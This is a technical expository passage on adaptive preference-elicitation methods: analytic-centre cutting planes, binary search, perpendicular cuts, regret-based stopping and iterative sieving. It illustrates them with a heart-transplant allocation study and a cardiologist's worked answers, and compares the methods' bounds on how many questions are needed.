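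1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

which is 5/9 for the triangle, where n = 2, and about 60% for six attributes, where n = 5. The guarantee holds for every direction of the cut, so even a badly chosen question removes a fixed share.

The drawback of using the centre of gravity is that computing it exactly becomes intractable as the number of attributes grows. Programs usually approximate it by averaging a large random sample from the region of possible weights.

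The centre of the smallest enclosing ball is the best single guess for limiting the worst-case error, because no other point has a smaller maximum distance to the rest of the region. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) use this centre for that reason in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, and it allows them to prove that their method converges. The centre can look odd as an estimate, as it does in the table, where it lies on the edge of the region and gives survival no weight. Finding it requires identifying the points that are farthest away. These are always corners, and the number of corners can grow very quickly as attributes and answers accumulate.

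The analytic centre takes the least computation of the three. The slack of a constraint is the amount by which a point satisfies it. At a point (w₁, w₂, w₃) in the half triangle, the slacks are w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₁ − w₂, and the analytic centre is the point where their product is largest. The product is zero on every edge, so the centre lies inside. Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a small system of linear equations, finds the centre almost instantly.

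However, Grünbaum's guarantee does not apply to the analytic centre. Unlike the other two centres, the analytic centre also depends on how the program records the region. If the program asked the same question twice and recorded w₁ ≥ w₂ both times, the region would not change, but the analytic centre would move from (0.592, 0.158, 0.250) to (0.683, 0.117, 0.200), because the repeated slack counts twice.

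For a questionnaire of ordinary size, saving computation is a weaker reason to use the analytic centre than it used to be. With six attributes and 30 clear answers, the region of possible weights has at most 1,056 corners, which a modern computer can list easily. Today it probably matters more that calculating the analytic centre also gives the direction in which the region is longest.

### Market research had the problem first

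Conjoint analysis is a family of techniques for estimating how much customers value each feature of a product. Researchers ask people about whole products, such as several versions of a Polaroid camera that differ in price, picture quality and other features, and infer the value of each feature from their answers. These values, called partworths, correspond to the weights.

Most such studies gave everyone the same questions. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) describes a method that instead adapts each respondent's questions to their earlier answers, to shrink the set of possible partworths as fast as possible. Respondents rated how much better one product was than another. Each rating gives an equation, which reduces the dimension of the set by one, and after enough answers no partworths satisfy all the equations.

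A year later Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, extended the idea to plain choices, which give inequalities. They set out four criteria for a good question:

- Nondominance: neither product is better on every feature, because everyone would choose the better one and the answer would reveal nothing.
- Feasibility: the boundary passes through the remaining region, so that every possible answer removes something.
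- Choice balance: the respondent is about equally likely to give each answer.
- Symmetry: the pieces left over are compact, which means cutting across the long axis.

When a question compares two products, a boundary through the polyhedron's centre and perpendicular to its longest axis meets all four criteria. Finding that axis exactly would require listing the polyhedron's corners, which was too slow for a web survey with many features. Toubia and colleagues therefore used a theorem by György Sonnevend to approximate the polyhedron with an ellipsoid around its analytic centre, because an ellipsoid's axes are easy to compute.

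Their program finds the two points where the longest axis meets the edge of the region. Each point is a set of partworths, so it describes an imaginary customer at one extreme of what is still possible. For each customer, the program looks for the product they would like best among those whose total value, using the partworths at the analytic centre, stays within a fixed limit. Both products have about the same total value by that measure, so a customer at the centre would be roughly indifferent between them, and the boundary passes close to the centre.

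The boundary passes only close to its intended position because products come in discrete versions. A camera, for example, opens in one of a few ways, and no mixture of these exists that would put the boundary exactly where it should be. Wei and colleagues also point out that the difference between the two chosen products may not point along the region's longest axis, so successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and nobody has proved that the region must shrink to a point.

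Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated customers, who chose among four products at a time. They compared it with random questions, a standard balanced design, and questions tuned to the average customer using pretest data. The simulation ignored the cost of the pretest, which favored the tuned questions. Adaptive questions did well in many settings, particularly when customers differed a lot from one another and had strong preferences, which make their answers more reliable. This makes sense because questions tuned to the average suit a population of similar people, and a wrong answer leads an adaptive questionnaire to choose later questions badly.

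The researchers also used the method with 354 web respondents to help design executive education programmes. They checked for choice balance by testing the estimate's predictions. If the questions are well balanced, the estimate after ten answers should predict all ten correctly but do no better than chance (25% with four options per question) on the answers still to come.

Balanced questions need not be exhausting, because the options tie only for someone whose partworths lie exactly at the centre, and few people's do. Bias is a more serious concern. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) found that estimates tend to be biased when a questionnaire keeps adapting its questions to make the options equally attractive. Their result concerns questions that ask for a rating, so it does not carry over directly to simple choices, but it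 is a reason to check the learned weights against questions that the program did not choose.

### How the heart study builds a question

The method spread beyond marketing. In *A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* (Karimi, Moazeni and Tuncel, 2018), for example, a decision maker answers questions while cutting planes narrow down the weights of the few factors that matter (between 1 and 20). Keeping the number of factors small makes the questions simpler and the algorithm faster.

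For the first phase of their questionnaire, Zilberstein and colleagues use the analytic centre cutting plane method (ACCPM), which Atkinson and Vaidya developed for convex optimisation in the 1990s. Hypothetical outcomes can take any value on a continuous scale, so the boundary can pass exactly through the analytic centre without a search through a catalogue of products.

The program finds the centre by minimising a barrier function, which rises towards infinity at the edges of the region:

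Φ(w) = −Σ log wᵢ − Σ log(a·w + δ) − Σ [log(δ − a·w) + log(δ + a·w)]

The first sum runs over the attributes. The second runs over the clear preferences, where a is the preferred profile minus the other one. The third runs over the answers "too close to call", each of which contributes two walls, one on either side of the line. Minimising a sum of negative logarithms is the same as maximising a product, so the lowest point of Φ is the analytic centre, written c below. (When δ is zero, the program treats a tie as an equation and drops the third sum.)

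Next comes the direction of the question. The curvature of the barrier at c shows how close the walls are. If the program moves away from c in direction z, the curvature is

Σ (a·z)² / (a·c)²

with one term for each wall, including the walls wᵢ ≥ 0. A nearby wall has a small slack a·c and so contributes a lot. Where the curvature is small, the walls are far off and the weights are still very uncertain. The program therefore picks the direction d, of length 1, that has the least curvature among all directions satisfying d·c = 0.

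The condition d·c = 0 makes the two profiles tie at the centre, so the boundary passes through c. Since every weight in c is positive, d must then have both positive and negative entries, so every question is a real trade-off and automatically meets the nondominance criterion. The paper also describes d as the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, which is correct only if the matrix is first restricted to directions with d·c = 0. Without the restriction, the direction after one answer in the example below would be about (0.990, 0.140, 0), which would be useless as a question because it raises life-years and survival together.

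To get two profiles, the program scales c to length 1, calls the result b, and takes a step of size τ from b in each direction along d:

x⁺ = (b + τd) / ‖b + τd‖ and x⁻ = (b − τd) / ‖b − τd‖

Dividing by the length puts both profiles back on the unit sphere. Because b and d are perpendicular, the two lengths are equal, and the distance between the profiles is 2τ/√(1 + τ²). Setting this equal to a chosen separation γ gives

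τ = γ / √(4 − γ²)

In the heart study γ is 0.3, so τ is about 0.152. If a step of this size would make some attribute negative, the program shortens it to 98% of the largest allowed step.

The difference between the profiles is x⁺ − x⁻ = γd, so the separation γ affects how different the two options look but not where the boundary falls. A larger γ makes it easier for a person to see which option is better, but it also produces more extreme profiles. A tolerance of 0.01 also blurs the boundary less when the profiles are further apart.

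The program ends this phase when the region of possible weights is small enough, or after 30 questions even if it isn't. Computing the region's diameter exactly would again mean listing its corners, so the program instead finds the smallest and largest value that each weight can still take. These values define a box whose diagonal is never shorter than the diameter. The region contains the true weights, so if its diameter is at most ε, every point in it is within ε of them. For an error of ε between vectors of length 1, the diameter has to be at most ε/√d, where d is the number of attributes. This is about 0.020 for the study's ε of 0.05 and six attributes.

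### Three answers from the cardiologist

At the start, the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the curvature is the same in every direction, so the program may begin with any trade-off. Say that it asks about life-years against survival, with d = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The scaled centre b is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), and the profiles are

x⁺ = (0.677, 0.465, 0.571) and x⁻ = (0.465, 0.677, 0.571)

In ordinary units, the first option gives 16.5 life-years per heart and 73.2% survival, and the second gives 12.9 life-years per heart and 83.8% survival. Access is 54.2% in both. Under her true weights, the options score 0.608 and 0.534, so she chooses the first. Her answer adds the cut w₁ ≥ w₂, which leaves half the triangle.

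The new centre maximises the product of four slacks, w₁ × w₂ × w₃ × (w₁ − w₂). At the maximum, w₃ is exactly 1/4. The other two weights sum to 0.75, and the product is largest when w₁ − w₂ is 0.75/√3, or about 0.433. This gives the centre in the table of middles, (0.592, 0.158, 0.250).

For the second question the curvature is no longer equal in all directions. It is lowest, at about 14.8, along d = (0.379, 0.043, −0.924), while in the perpendicular direction it is about 45.4. The program therefore asks about access, which the first answer told it nothing about. The scaled centre is (0.894, 0.240, 0.378), and a step of 0.152 each way gives

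x⁺ = (0.941, 0.243, 0.235) and x⁻ = (0.827, 0.231, 0.512)

The cardiologist now compares 21.0 life-years, 62.2% survival and 34.1% access with 19.1 life-years, 61.5% survival and 50.7% access. She again prefers the first, by 0.661 to 0.631. Dividing the cut d·w ≥ 0 by 0.924 gives

w₃ ≤ 0.410w₁ + 0.046w₂

This removes the part of the region around the access corner, and the centre moves to (0.743, 0.154, 0.102).

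The third question is again about life-years and survival, along d = (0.203, −0.979, 0.003). She chooses between 21.8 life-years with 52.6% survival and 20.8 life-years with 67.3% survival, at almost the same level of access. This time she prefers the second option, by 0.664 to 0.627, so the survival weight w₂ is at least 0.207w₁ + 0.003w₃ and can no longer be close to zero.

| After | Analytic centre | Area left | Diameter | Diagonal of box | Distance from centre to true weights |
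|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 100% | 1.414 | 1.732 | 0.334 |
| Answer 1 | (0.592, 0.158, 0.250) | 50.0% | 1.414 | 1.500 | 0.136 |
| Answer 2 | (0.743, 0.154, 0.102) | 21.1% | 0.743 | 0.828 | 0.179 |
| Answer 3 | (0.611, 0.303, 0.086) | 13.0% | 0.517 | 0.618 | 0.084 |

The first answer halved the area of the set of possible weights but didn't change its diameter, because the life-years corner and the access corner both remained in the set. The second answer cut the diameter almost in half.

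It also made the estimate worse, moving the centre from 0.136 to 0.179 away from her true weights, even though her answer was correct and the region shrank. Each answer shifts the centre away from the new boundary, and her true weights may lie close to that boundary. A designer therefore can't judge progress by watching the estimate settle. Only the size of the region gives a guarantee. This questionnaire needs more questions, because the box diagonal is 0.618 and the target for three attributes is 0.029.

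The third answer's cut through the analytic centre left 61% of the region that remained after the second answer, whereas a cut through the centre of gravity could have left at most 56%. The difference is small here, but in general there is no fixed limit on the share that a cut through the analytic centre can leave. Zilberstein and colleagues report that ACCPM can stall when they ask for very precise weights, and they can't say in advance how many questions it will need.

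### Profiles that no policy can reach

The profiles above are all hypothetical. The heart study also uses hypothetical profiles, which Zilberstein and colleagues draw from all vectors of non-negative scores with length 1.

Hypothetical profiles allow any cut through the set of possible weights. Achievable profiles allow only the cuts given by differences between real policies, and these cuts can be very poor. In the study's simulations, the rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain produced 10.21 life-years per heart and a transplant rate of 60.8% for patients from distressed communities. The optimised policy produced 10.10 life-years per heart and a rate of 66.2%. Waitlist survival was 87.4% under both.

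Suppose the cardiologist compares these two outcomes. On the 0-to-1 scales, the first is better by 0.0065 on life-years and the second by 0.09 on access. She would choose the first only if she gave life-years more than about 14 times the weight of access. Nearly everyone will choose the second, and that answer removes less than 7% of the triangle. Comparing either outcome with the present policy is no more useful, because the present policy is worse than both on all three attributes. Real policies tend to make bad questions because the obviously inferior ones drop out and the good ones resemble each other.

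A drawback of hypothetical profiles is that people may not believe them. In the second and third questions above, every option offers at least 19 life-years per heart, nearly twice what the policy most focused on life-years achieved in the simulations. This happens because the program builds its profiles around the current estimate of the weights, so a person who cares a lot about life-years gets questions in which life-years are very high. For someone with the study's average weights, the late questions of this phase would centre on about 17.6 life-years per heart. The present policy averages 4.53, slightly below the bottom of the study's range.

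This wouldn't matter if utility were exactly linear, because an extra life-year would always have the same value. But a doctor who is shown 21 life-years per heart may feel that the system already does very well on life-years and give more weight to fairness. The optimiser would then apply trade-offs she made for unrealistic outcomes to the real system.

Adding the same amounts to both profiles is a partial remedy. Wei and colleagues note that this leaves the cut unchanged, because the cut depends only on the difference between the profiles, and they mention it as a way to make profiles simpler to compare or more lifelike. For example, subtracting 10.2 life-years from both options in the cardiologist's second question turns 21.0 against 19.1 into 10.8 against 8.9, and both options now look like something a transplant system might deliver. The profiles no longer have length 1, but that is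 not required for the cut.

The heart study did not vary how realistic the numbers were, so it does not show whether people answer more reliably when the numbers are realistic. If people gave the same answers with realistic and unrealistic numbers, that would be some evidence for linearity. If the answers differed, we should trust the realistic version, because it measures the trade-offs the policy will face.

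The choice also depends on what the weights are for. Some work on kidney allocation by Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu elicits preferences over a currently feasible set, which is enough to pick one of a few existing policies. The heart study aims for reusable weights, which require cuts in every direction, and those cuts are hard to make without hypothetical differences.

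## How many answers are enough, and which methods are guaranteed to get there?

After the cardiologist's three answers, the region of possible weights is still far too large to stop, and it matters whether she faces ten more questions or two hundred. A designer can have two kinds of assurance that the answers will be enough. An advance guarantee is a number of questions, known before the first is asked, that is always enough. An after-the-fact certificate is an error bound that the program can calculate only once the answers are in. All the guarantees below assume that people answer without mistakes.

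### A floor for every method

Suppose a method uses Q questions, each with three possible answers. There are then at most 3^Q different lists of answers. Two people with the same list get the same estimate, because the estimate depends only on the answers. If their true weight vectors are more than 2ε apart, that estimate can't be within ε of both. So if the estimate must always be within ε of the truth, any two weight vectors more than 2ε apart must produce different lists.

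The number of transcripts must therefore be at least the number of weight vectors that fit into the space with gaps of more than 2ε. A line of length 1 has room for about 1/ε such points, a square for about (1/ε)², and so on. Weight vectors of length 1 form a curved surface with d − 1 dimensions, so there is room for about (1/ε)^(d−1) of them. Leaving constant factors aside,

3^Q ≥ (1/ε)^(d−1), so Q ≥ (d − 1) × log(1/ε) / log 3

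The number of questions therefore grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), which Zilberstein and colleagues prove by the same packing argument. For six attributes and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 13.6, or about 14 questions.

Including the constants changes the answer a little. The surface of possible weights has a five-dimensional area of π³/64, or about 0.484, and covering it takes at least 294,000 balls of radius 0.05. Eleven three-way answers have only 3¹¹, or about 177,000, possible combinations, so at least 12 answers are necessary. But someone who says "too close to call" only when two profiles tie exactly will almost never say it, so nearly all weight vectors have to be told apart by two-way answers. Eighteen two-way answers have only 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations, so this respondent needs at least 19 questions.

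Halving ε adds only about five questions to the minimum number of questions, one for each free dimension, and adding a seventh attribute adds about four. This minimum depends on utility being linear. For utilities that are only assumed to increase with every attribute, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best outcome for two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with d.

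### Why halving the region is not enough

A method that halves the volume of the region of possible weights with every answer isn't guaranteed to come close to this floor, because the error depends on the region's diameter.

Suppose the program only asks the cardiologist to trade life-years against survival, with access equal in both options. Every such question draws a line from the access corner of the triangle to the opposite side. If each line halves the remaining area, ten answers reduce it to less than a thousandth of the original. The remaining region is a sliver that determines the ratio of the life-years weight to the survival weight almost exactly. But the sliver still runs from the access corner to the opposite side, where access has no weight. Its length is about 1.26, compared with 1.41 for the whole triangle, so the estimated weight on access can still be badly wrong.

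Although no sensible program would ask ten questions like these in a row, guaranteeing a method in advance means ruling out every sequence of nearly parallel cuts, including less obvious ones in five dimensions.

Cutting-plane methods have proven bounds in convex optimisation, but these don't carry over to learning weights from comparisons. In optimisation, the program looks for any point in a target region that contains at least a small ball, such as the set of nearly optimal solutions. If the current centre is outside the target, the next cut separates the two and keeps the whole target, including the ball. The remaining volume shrinks with every cut but can't fall below the volume of the ball, so the program must reach the target within a fixed number of steps.

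In elicitation, the target would be the set of all estimates within ε of the true weights. The cardiologist's answer shows which side of a line her weights are on, but the line may pass close to them and cut off part of the target. Only her true weight vector is certain to remain after every cut, and a single point has no volume. The volume of the remaining region can therefore shrink towards zero without guaranteeing that the estimate is close to the true weights.

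This is why the only guarantee for the analytic centre method (ACCPM) is a certificate calculated after the questions end, based on the size of the remaining region.

### Binary search, one direction at a time

One way to keep the region from staying long in some direction is to handle each direction separately. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) do this in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* with binary search, the method of guessing a number between 1 and 100 by asking whether it is above 50, then above 25 or 75, and so on.

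Their algorithm lays d − 1 perpendicular axes across the set of weights that sum to 1. Each question halves the region's length along the current axis. Once this length is at most 2ε/√(d − 1), the algorithm moves on to the next axis. In the end the true weights lie in a box whose sides are no longer than that. The point farthest from the centre of such a box is a corner, half a diagonal away:

½ × √(d − 1) × 2ε/√(d − 1) = ε

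The centre of the box is therefore an accurate enough estimate.

For the cardiologist, one axis can be w₁, the weight of life-years, and the other w₂ − w₃, the weight of survival minus the weight of access. To test whether w₁ is above some value t, the program asks her to compare the profiles (1 − t, 0, 0) and (0, t, t). The first scores (1 − t)w₁ and the second scores t(w₂ + w₃) = t(1 − w₁), so she prefers the first exactly when w₁ is greater than t. With t = 0.5, she chooses between 13.5 life-years with 50% survival and 20% access, and 5 life-years with 75% survival and 50% access. She prefers the first, which scores 0.30 against 0.20 for the second.

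With ε = 0.05 for weights that sum to 1, the search takes nine questions.

| Question | Is it true that | Her answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ > 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | w₁ > 0.75 | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | w₁ > 0.625 | No | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | w₁ > 0.563 | Yes | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 5 | w₁ > 0.594 | Yes | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 6 | w₂ − w₃ > 0 | Yes | 0 to 0.406 |
| 7 | w₂ − w₃ > 0.203 | No | 0 to 0.203 |
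| 8 | w₂ − w₃ > 0.102 | No | 0 to 0.102 |
| 9 | w₂ − w₃ > 0.051 | Yes | 0.051 to 0.102 |

The middle of the final box is (0.609, 0.233, 0.157), which is 0.020 from her true weights.

For the heart study's six attributes, the same reasoning shows that 35 questions are enough, less than twice the floor of 19. The study's target of 0.05 again becomes 0.020 for weights that sum to 1, so each side of the box must be at most 0.018. The region is at most √2 long in any direction, and seven halvings reduce that to 0.011. Seven questions for each of the five axes make 35. In general, the number of questions grows as d log(d/ε), which Zilberstein and colleagues call near-optimal.

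The drawback of binary search is that it leaves some attributes until very late. Five answers narrow the weight of life-years to within about 0.03 but give no information about how the rest divides between survival and access. The diameter of the region is still 0.574, whereas ACCPM reduced it to 0.517 after three answers. If a respondent gave up halfway, ACCPM would provide a much better estimate. Binary search also ends each axis with near ties, which are hard for a real person to judge. In question 8, the respondent must say whether a difference of 0.100 is greater than 0.102.

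### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues also studied the case where the analyst can't choose the questions and receives pairs drawn at random from a fixed source. Their two goals were to predict a person's answers to new pairs from the same source and to recover the person's weights.

Prediction is possible whatever the source. With error-free answers, the number of comparisons needed is at most of the order of

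(d + log(1/q)) / p

where p is the acceptable share of wrong predictions and q the acceptable chance that learning fails. This follows from a known theorem about learning to separate points with a flat boundary. For six attributes, with p and q both 5%, the formula gives about 180 comparisons, constants aside.

Recovering the weights can be impossible, however many comparisons there are. To prove this, Ge and colleagues imagine a source that only produces pairs in which one profile is better on every attribute. Everyone chooses the better profile whatever their weights, so a person who cares only about life-years gives the same answers as one who cares only about survival. Their weight vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least half that distance, about 0.71, from one of them.

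In this example, any set of non-negative weights predicts every answer correctly, so predicting the answers to easy questions is no evidence that the weights are right. The source is artificial, but real policies can closely resemble it, as the current heart policy did in the comparison with its simulated alternatives.

Analysts who choose the pairs themselves avoid this problem, and the number of questions they need depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε. Ge and colleagues point out that developers who train language models on human comparisons also tend to select the pairs carefully first, and say their result partly explains why that effort is worthwhile.

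### Perpendicular cuts through the centre of a ball

Wei and colleagues obtain a guarantee by cutting the region in every direction in each round. Let n = d − 1 be the number of free dimensions. At the start of a round, the program finds the smallest ball that contains the region. It then asks n questions whose cuts all pass through the centre of the ball at right angles to one another. Unlike the older polyhedral method, this one fixes the cut first and then solves linear equations for the difference between the profiles.

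The guarantee comes from a short piece of geometry. Let r be the radius of the ball. The n cuts divide it into 2ⁿ equal pieces, and the answers show which piece contains the true weights. Put the origin at the centre of the ball and turn the axes so that this piece consists of all points v with no negative coordinates and a length of at most r. We want a smaller ball that contains the whole piece. If its centre is at (s, s, …, s), the squared distance from the centre to v is

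‖v‖² − 2s(v₁ + … + vₙ) + ns²

For non-negative coordinates, the sum v₁ + … + vₙ is at least as large as the length ‖v‖. Writing ρ for this length, the squared distance is therefore at most

ρ² − 2sρ + ns²

As a function of ρ, this is a parabola that opens upwards, so its largest value between 0 and r is at one of the two ends. These values are ns² and r² − 2sr + ns². With s = r/n, they become r²/n and r²(1 − 1/n). For n ≥ 2, the latter is at least as large, so the piece fits inside a ball of radius

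r√(1 − 1/n)

No smaller ball can contain the piece, because its n tips, where one coordinate equals r and the others are 0, are all exactly this far from their common centre. The result agrees with Wei and colleagues' theorem that the diameter after k rounds is at most twice the initial radius times (√(1 − 1/n))^k.

With six attributes, n is 5 and the radius falls by a factor of √0.8, or about 0.894, in each round of five questions. The smallest ball around the initial region has a radius of √(5/6), or 0.913. To get the centre within 0.020 of the true weights, as in the calculation for binary search, we need

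0.913 × 0.894ᵏ ≤ 0.020

This takes 35 rounds, or 175 questions, which is far too many to ask of a volunteer. The paper's corollary gives 205 questions for the same target because it bounds the distance from the true weights to every remaining point, not just to the centre. When the number of attributes n is large, each round takes n questions but reduces the radius by a fraction of only about 1/(2n), so the total number of questions grows with the square of n.

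Progress is usually faster than the guarantee, because the region fills only part of the ball. The cardiologist's triangle starts with its centre at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and a radius of 0.816. Suppose the first round's two questions establish that w₁ ≥ 1/3 and w₂ ≥ w₃. The remaining region is a smaller triangle that fits in a ball of radius 0.471, whereas the method guarantees only a radius of at most 0.577.

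Some questions in a round can be nearly useless because all the cuts in the round pass through the same centre, even after earlier answers have changed the region. In the paper's worked example, a simulated person chooses between (0, 1, 0) and (0.08, 0.92, 0.70). Choosing the second option means giving up 0.08 on the second attribute to gain 0.08 on the first and 0.70 on the third. By my area calculation, only about 9% of the weight vectors still possible at that stage favour the first option.

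 Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove less per cut on average for this reason.

They tested it on 100 simulated customers choosing wireless headsets with four attributes, including price. The program had no advance information about whether each attribute counted for or against a headset, and one measure of success was how soon it got all four signs right. After about ten questions, every weight vector left in each customer's region had the correct signs. Wei and colleagues put the worst-case bound at 39 questions, though their formula gives 51 for a customer with the average weights, which makes the bound look even more cautious. The diameter of the region shrank identically for all customers, whereas under the older polyhedral method it varied from one customer to another between questions 5 and 20.

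The test was easy. The customers never made mistakes, and their weights for price, battery life and comfort varied around the same averages with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the experiment effectively tested one type of customer with small variations. The signs of the weights also don't matter in the heart study, where every weight is assumed to be non-negative. The paper's abstract fairly describes the convergence for linear utilities as comparable to that of the older method, to which the new method adds a proof of convergence.

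### Keeping track of thin directions

In contextual search, the analyst controls even less of each cut. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, give the example of a firm that sells a stream of different products, whose market values are a linear function of their features with unknown coefficients. The firm sets a price for each product and learns only whether it sold. The firm chooses where to place the cut, but the next product's features determine the cut's direction. The aim is to make as few guesses as possible that are wrong by more than ε.

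An obvious strategy is to cut through the region's centre of gravity every time, relying on Grünbaum's theorem. Lobel and colleagues prove that this can still lead to on the order of d² log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes, because an adversary can choose directions so that most of the lost volume comes from directions in which the region is already thin.

Their remedy is to keep a list of thin directions. When the region's width in some direction falls below a small threshold, the algorithm adds that direction to the list and from then on treats the region as a box along it. The region becomes a kind of cylinder, and the algorithm cuts through its centre of gravity. It measures progress by the volume of the region's shadow on the directions that are not yet thin, so flattening a thin direction further no longer counts. The algorithm then makes at most on the order of d log(d/ε) mistakes. This is close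 to their lower bound of d log(1/(ε√d)), which they prove with a sequence of questions that amounts to d separate one-dimensional searches.

The result also applies to pairwise queries. Because the weights sum to 1, asking whether u·w is at least t is the same as asking whether (u − t(1, …, 1))·w is at least 0, which is a comparison of two profiles. An analyst who can choose directions freely can pick one in which the region is still wider than ε, as long as one exists. The theorem limits how many times this can happen, so the questionnaire must end.

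However, the constants make this guarantee useless for a short survey. In the proof, each cut is certain to remove only about 14% of the shadow's volume. The threshold for a thin direction is ε²/(16d(d + 1)²), which is less than a millionth for five dimensions and ε = 0.05. A rough calculation with these figures gives several hundred questions.

### Do cutting planes lack a guarantee?

Zilberstein and colleagues write that ACCPM, "like other cutting plane methods for preference elicitation", has no bound on the number of questions needed for a given accuracy. No one has proved such a bound for ACCPM or the older polyhedral method, but the claim is too broad for cutting plane methods in general. Three methods, one each from Ge, Lobel and Wei and their colleagues, also cut a region of possible weights with planes, and all three have such a bound.

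Wei and colleagues also overlook some of this work. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first quantitative convergence analysis of a deterministic polyhedral method that uses adaptive pairwise comparisons. But binary search is arguably such a method, and Ge and colleagues had already proved a smaller bound for it in 2024.

The table gives the guarantees for six attributes and an error of 0.05 between vectors of length 1.

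| Method | Growth of the bound | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for any method, two-way answers | d log(1/ε) | 19 |
| Binary search (Ge and colleagues) | d log(d/ε) | 35 |
| Perpendicular cuts (Wei and colleagues) | d² log(d/ε) | 175 |
| Contextual search (Lobel and colleagues) | d log(d/ε) | Several hundred |
| ACCPM (Zilberstein and colleagues) | None known | None known |

Except for the lower bound, these are worst-case upper bounds, so they don't show which method is fastest for a typical person. ACCPM may also have a good bound that nobody has found yet. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted both ACCPM's early speed and a guarantee, so they follow it with a sieving phase that has a bound on the expected number of questions.

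### When the weights are not needed

A committee that only has to pick one of a few existing policies can often stop long before it knows the weights. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, base the decision to stop on regret, which is the utility a person loses because the system chose one option when another was better. The maximum regret of an option x is the largest loss that is possible given the answers so far:

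MR(x) = max (w·y − w·x)

where the maximum is over all weight vectors w in the region and all available options y. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and stops asking when this is low enough. If it is zero, the option is the best one for every weight vector that is still possible.

The simulated heart policies show how soon this can happen. Of the two that the cardiologist compared earlier, the largest-gain rule scored only 0.0065 higher on life-years, while the optimised policy scored 0.09 higher on access. Before she has answered anything, the optimised policy has a maximum regret of 0.0065, which would occur if she cared only about life-years. The largest-gain rule has a maximum regret of 0.09. A committee willing to accept a loss of 0.01 can therefore adopt the optimised policy without asking her any questions.

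Boutilier and colleagues argue that how much to ask should depend on how the answers would affect the decision. Preferences about impossible outcomes don't matter directly, and neither do exact preferences among options that have already been ruled out. They compared several strategies for choosing questions. One always halves the largest remaining uncertainty about the utility function, much as the polyhedral methods do, and has the best theoretical guarantee. Another, which concentrates on the parts of the utility function that affect the currently recommended option, worked much better in practice. Their experiments mostly used questions about whether a utility is above or below some bound, so the results may not hold as strongly for comparisons of profiles.

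Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, apply a similar idea to the analytic hierarchy process, with whole options in place of features. A full set of comparisons among 15 options takes 105 judgements. Their program updates the ranking after every answer and usually pairs the leader next with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when the probability of losing more than a set tolerance is low enough. In simulations with a tolerance of 5% and a limit of two additional comparisons per option, this rule avoided 11% to 36% of those comparisons. When the program stopped under this rule, losses exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of runs, within the intended 10%.

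### From regret back to weights

If every profile of length 1 is available, however, low regret and accurate weights amount to the same thing. Let w and ŵ be the true and estimated weights, both scaled to length 1. The best profile for the true weights is w itself, with a utility of w·w = 1. A system that relies on the estimate chooses ŵ, with a utility of w·ŵ. The regret is therefore 1 − w·ŵ. The squared distance between the two vectors is

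‖w − ŵ‖² = 2 − 2w·ŵ

so the regret is exactly half the squared error in the weights. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a regret of only 0.00125. Conversely, a designer who could accept a regret of 0.01 over the whole sphere would need weights accurate to about 0.14.

For a small set of policies, the connection works in one direction only. Accurate weights still keep regret low. If the estimate favours x over y although y is truly better, the loss is at most

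ε × ‖x − y‖

whatever the two profiles are. This loss is proportional to ε rather than to ε², because real policies may be separate points without the smooth range of intermediate profiles that the sphere offers. But low regret does not imply accurate weights, as the committee that asked no questions shows.

Its bound of 0.0065 no longer applies once the options change. Suppose that new technology makes the earlier profiles X = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and Y = (0.4, 0.8, 0.5) achievable. The committee now has to weigh life-years against survival, a trade-off that made no difference to its previous decision. It could lose up to 0.4 by picking X and up to 0.2 by picking Y. If it had weights accurate to 0.05 and followed the estimate, it could lose at most 0.05 × 0.447, or about 0.022.

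A committee that uses regret to decide when to stop would then have to go back to its respondents. It could build on their earlier answers, because every cut from those answers remains valid as long as people's values stay the same.

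## How does sorting candidate outcomes give a guarantee, and what does adding cutting planes gain?

Among profiles of length 1, a user's favourite is her own weight vector, and any other profile has lower utility by half its squared distance from that vector. A program can therefore learn her weights by searching for her favourite profile, and any profile she likes almost as much will be close to those weights.

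There are infinitely many profiles of length 1, so Zilberstein and colleagues replace them with a finite grid, called a cover, chosen so that every profile is within ε/√2 of some grid point. For ε = 0.05, that distance is about 0.035, and a grid for six attributes needs at least 1.7 million points. This figure comes from the same kind of volume calculation as the lower bound of 19 questions. Comparing the current favourite with each candidate in the grid would take more than a million questions.

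But utility is linear, so a few answers can settle many comparisons that haven't been asked. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a search method called iterative sieving. The method is meant for problems such as finding the cheapest spanning tree of a network when the program can't see the costs and can only ask which of two complete solutions is cheaper. The paper proves that, for any family of subsets of n items, n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best subset, though the computation may still take exponentially long. Zilberstein and colleagues adapt the method, which looks for the lowest score, to look for the highest.

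### One round of sieving

Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of about 2k candidates, where k is a number chosen in advance, and add the best profile found so far.
2. Sort the sample from best to worst by asking the user to compare pairs.
3. Keep the top profile as the new incumbent.
4. Discard every candidate, inside or outside the sample, that cannot beat the incumbent given this order.

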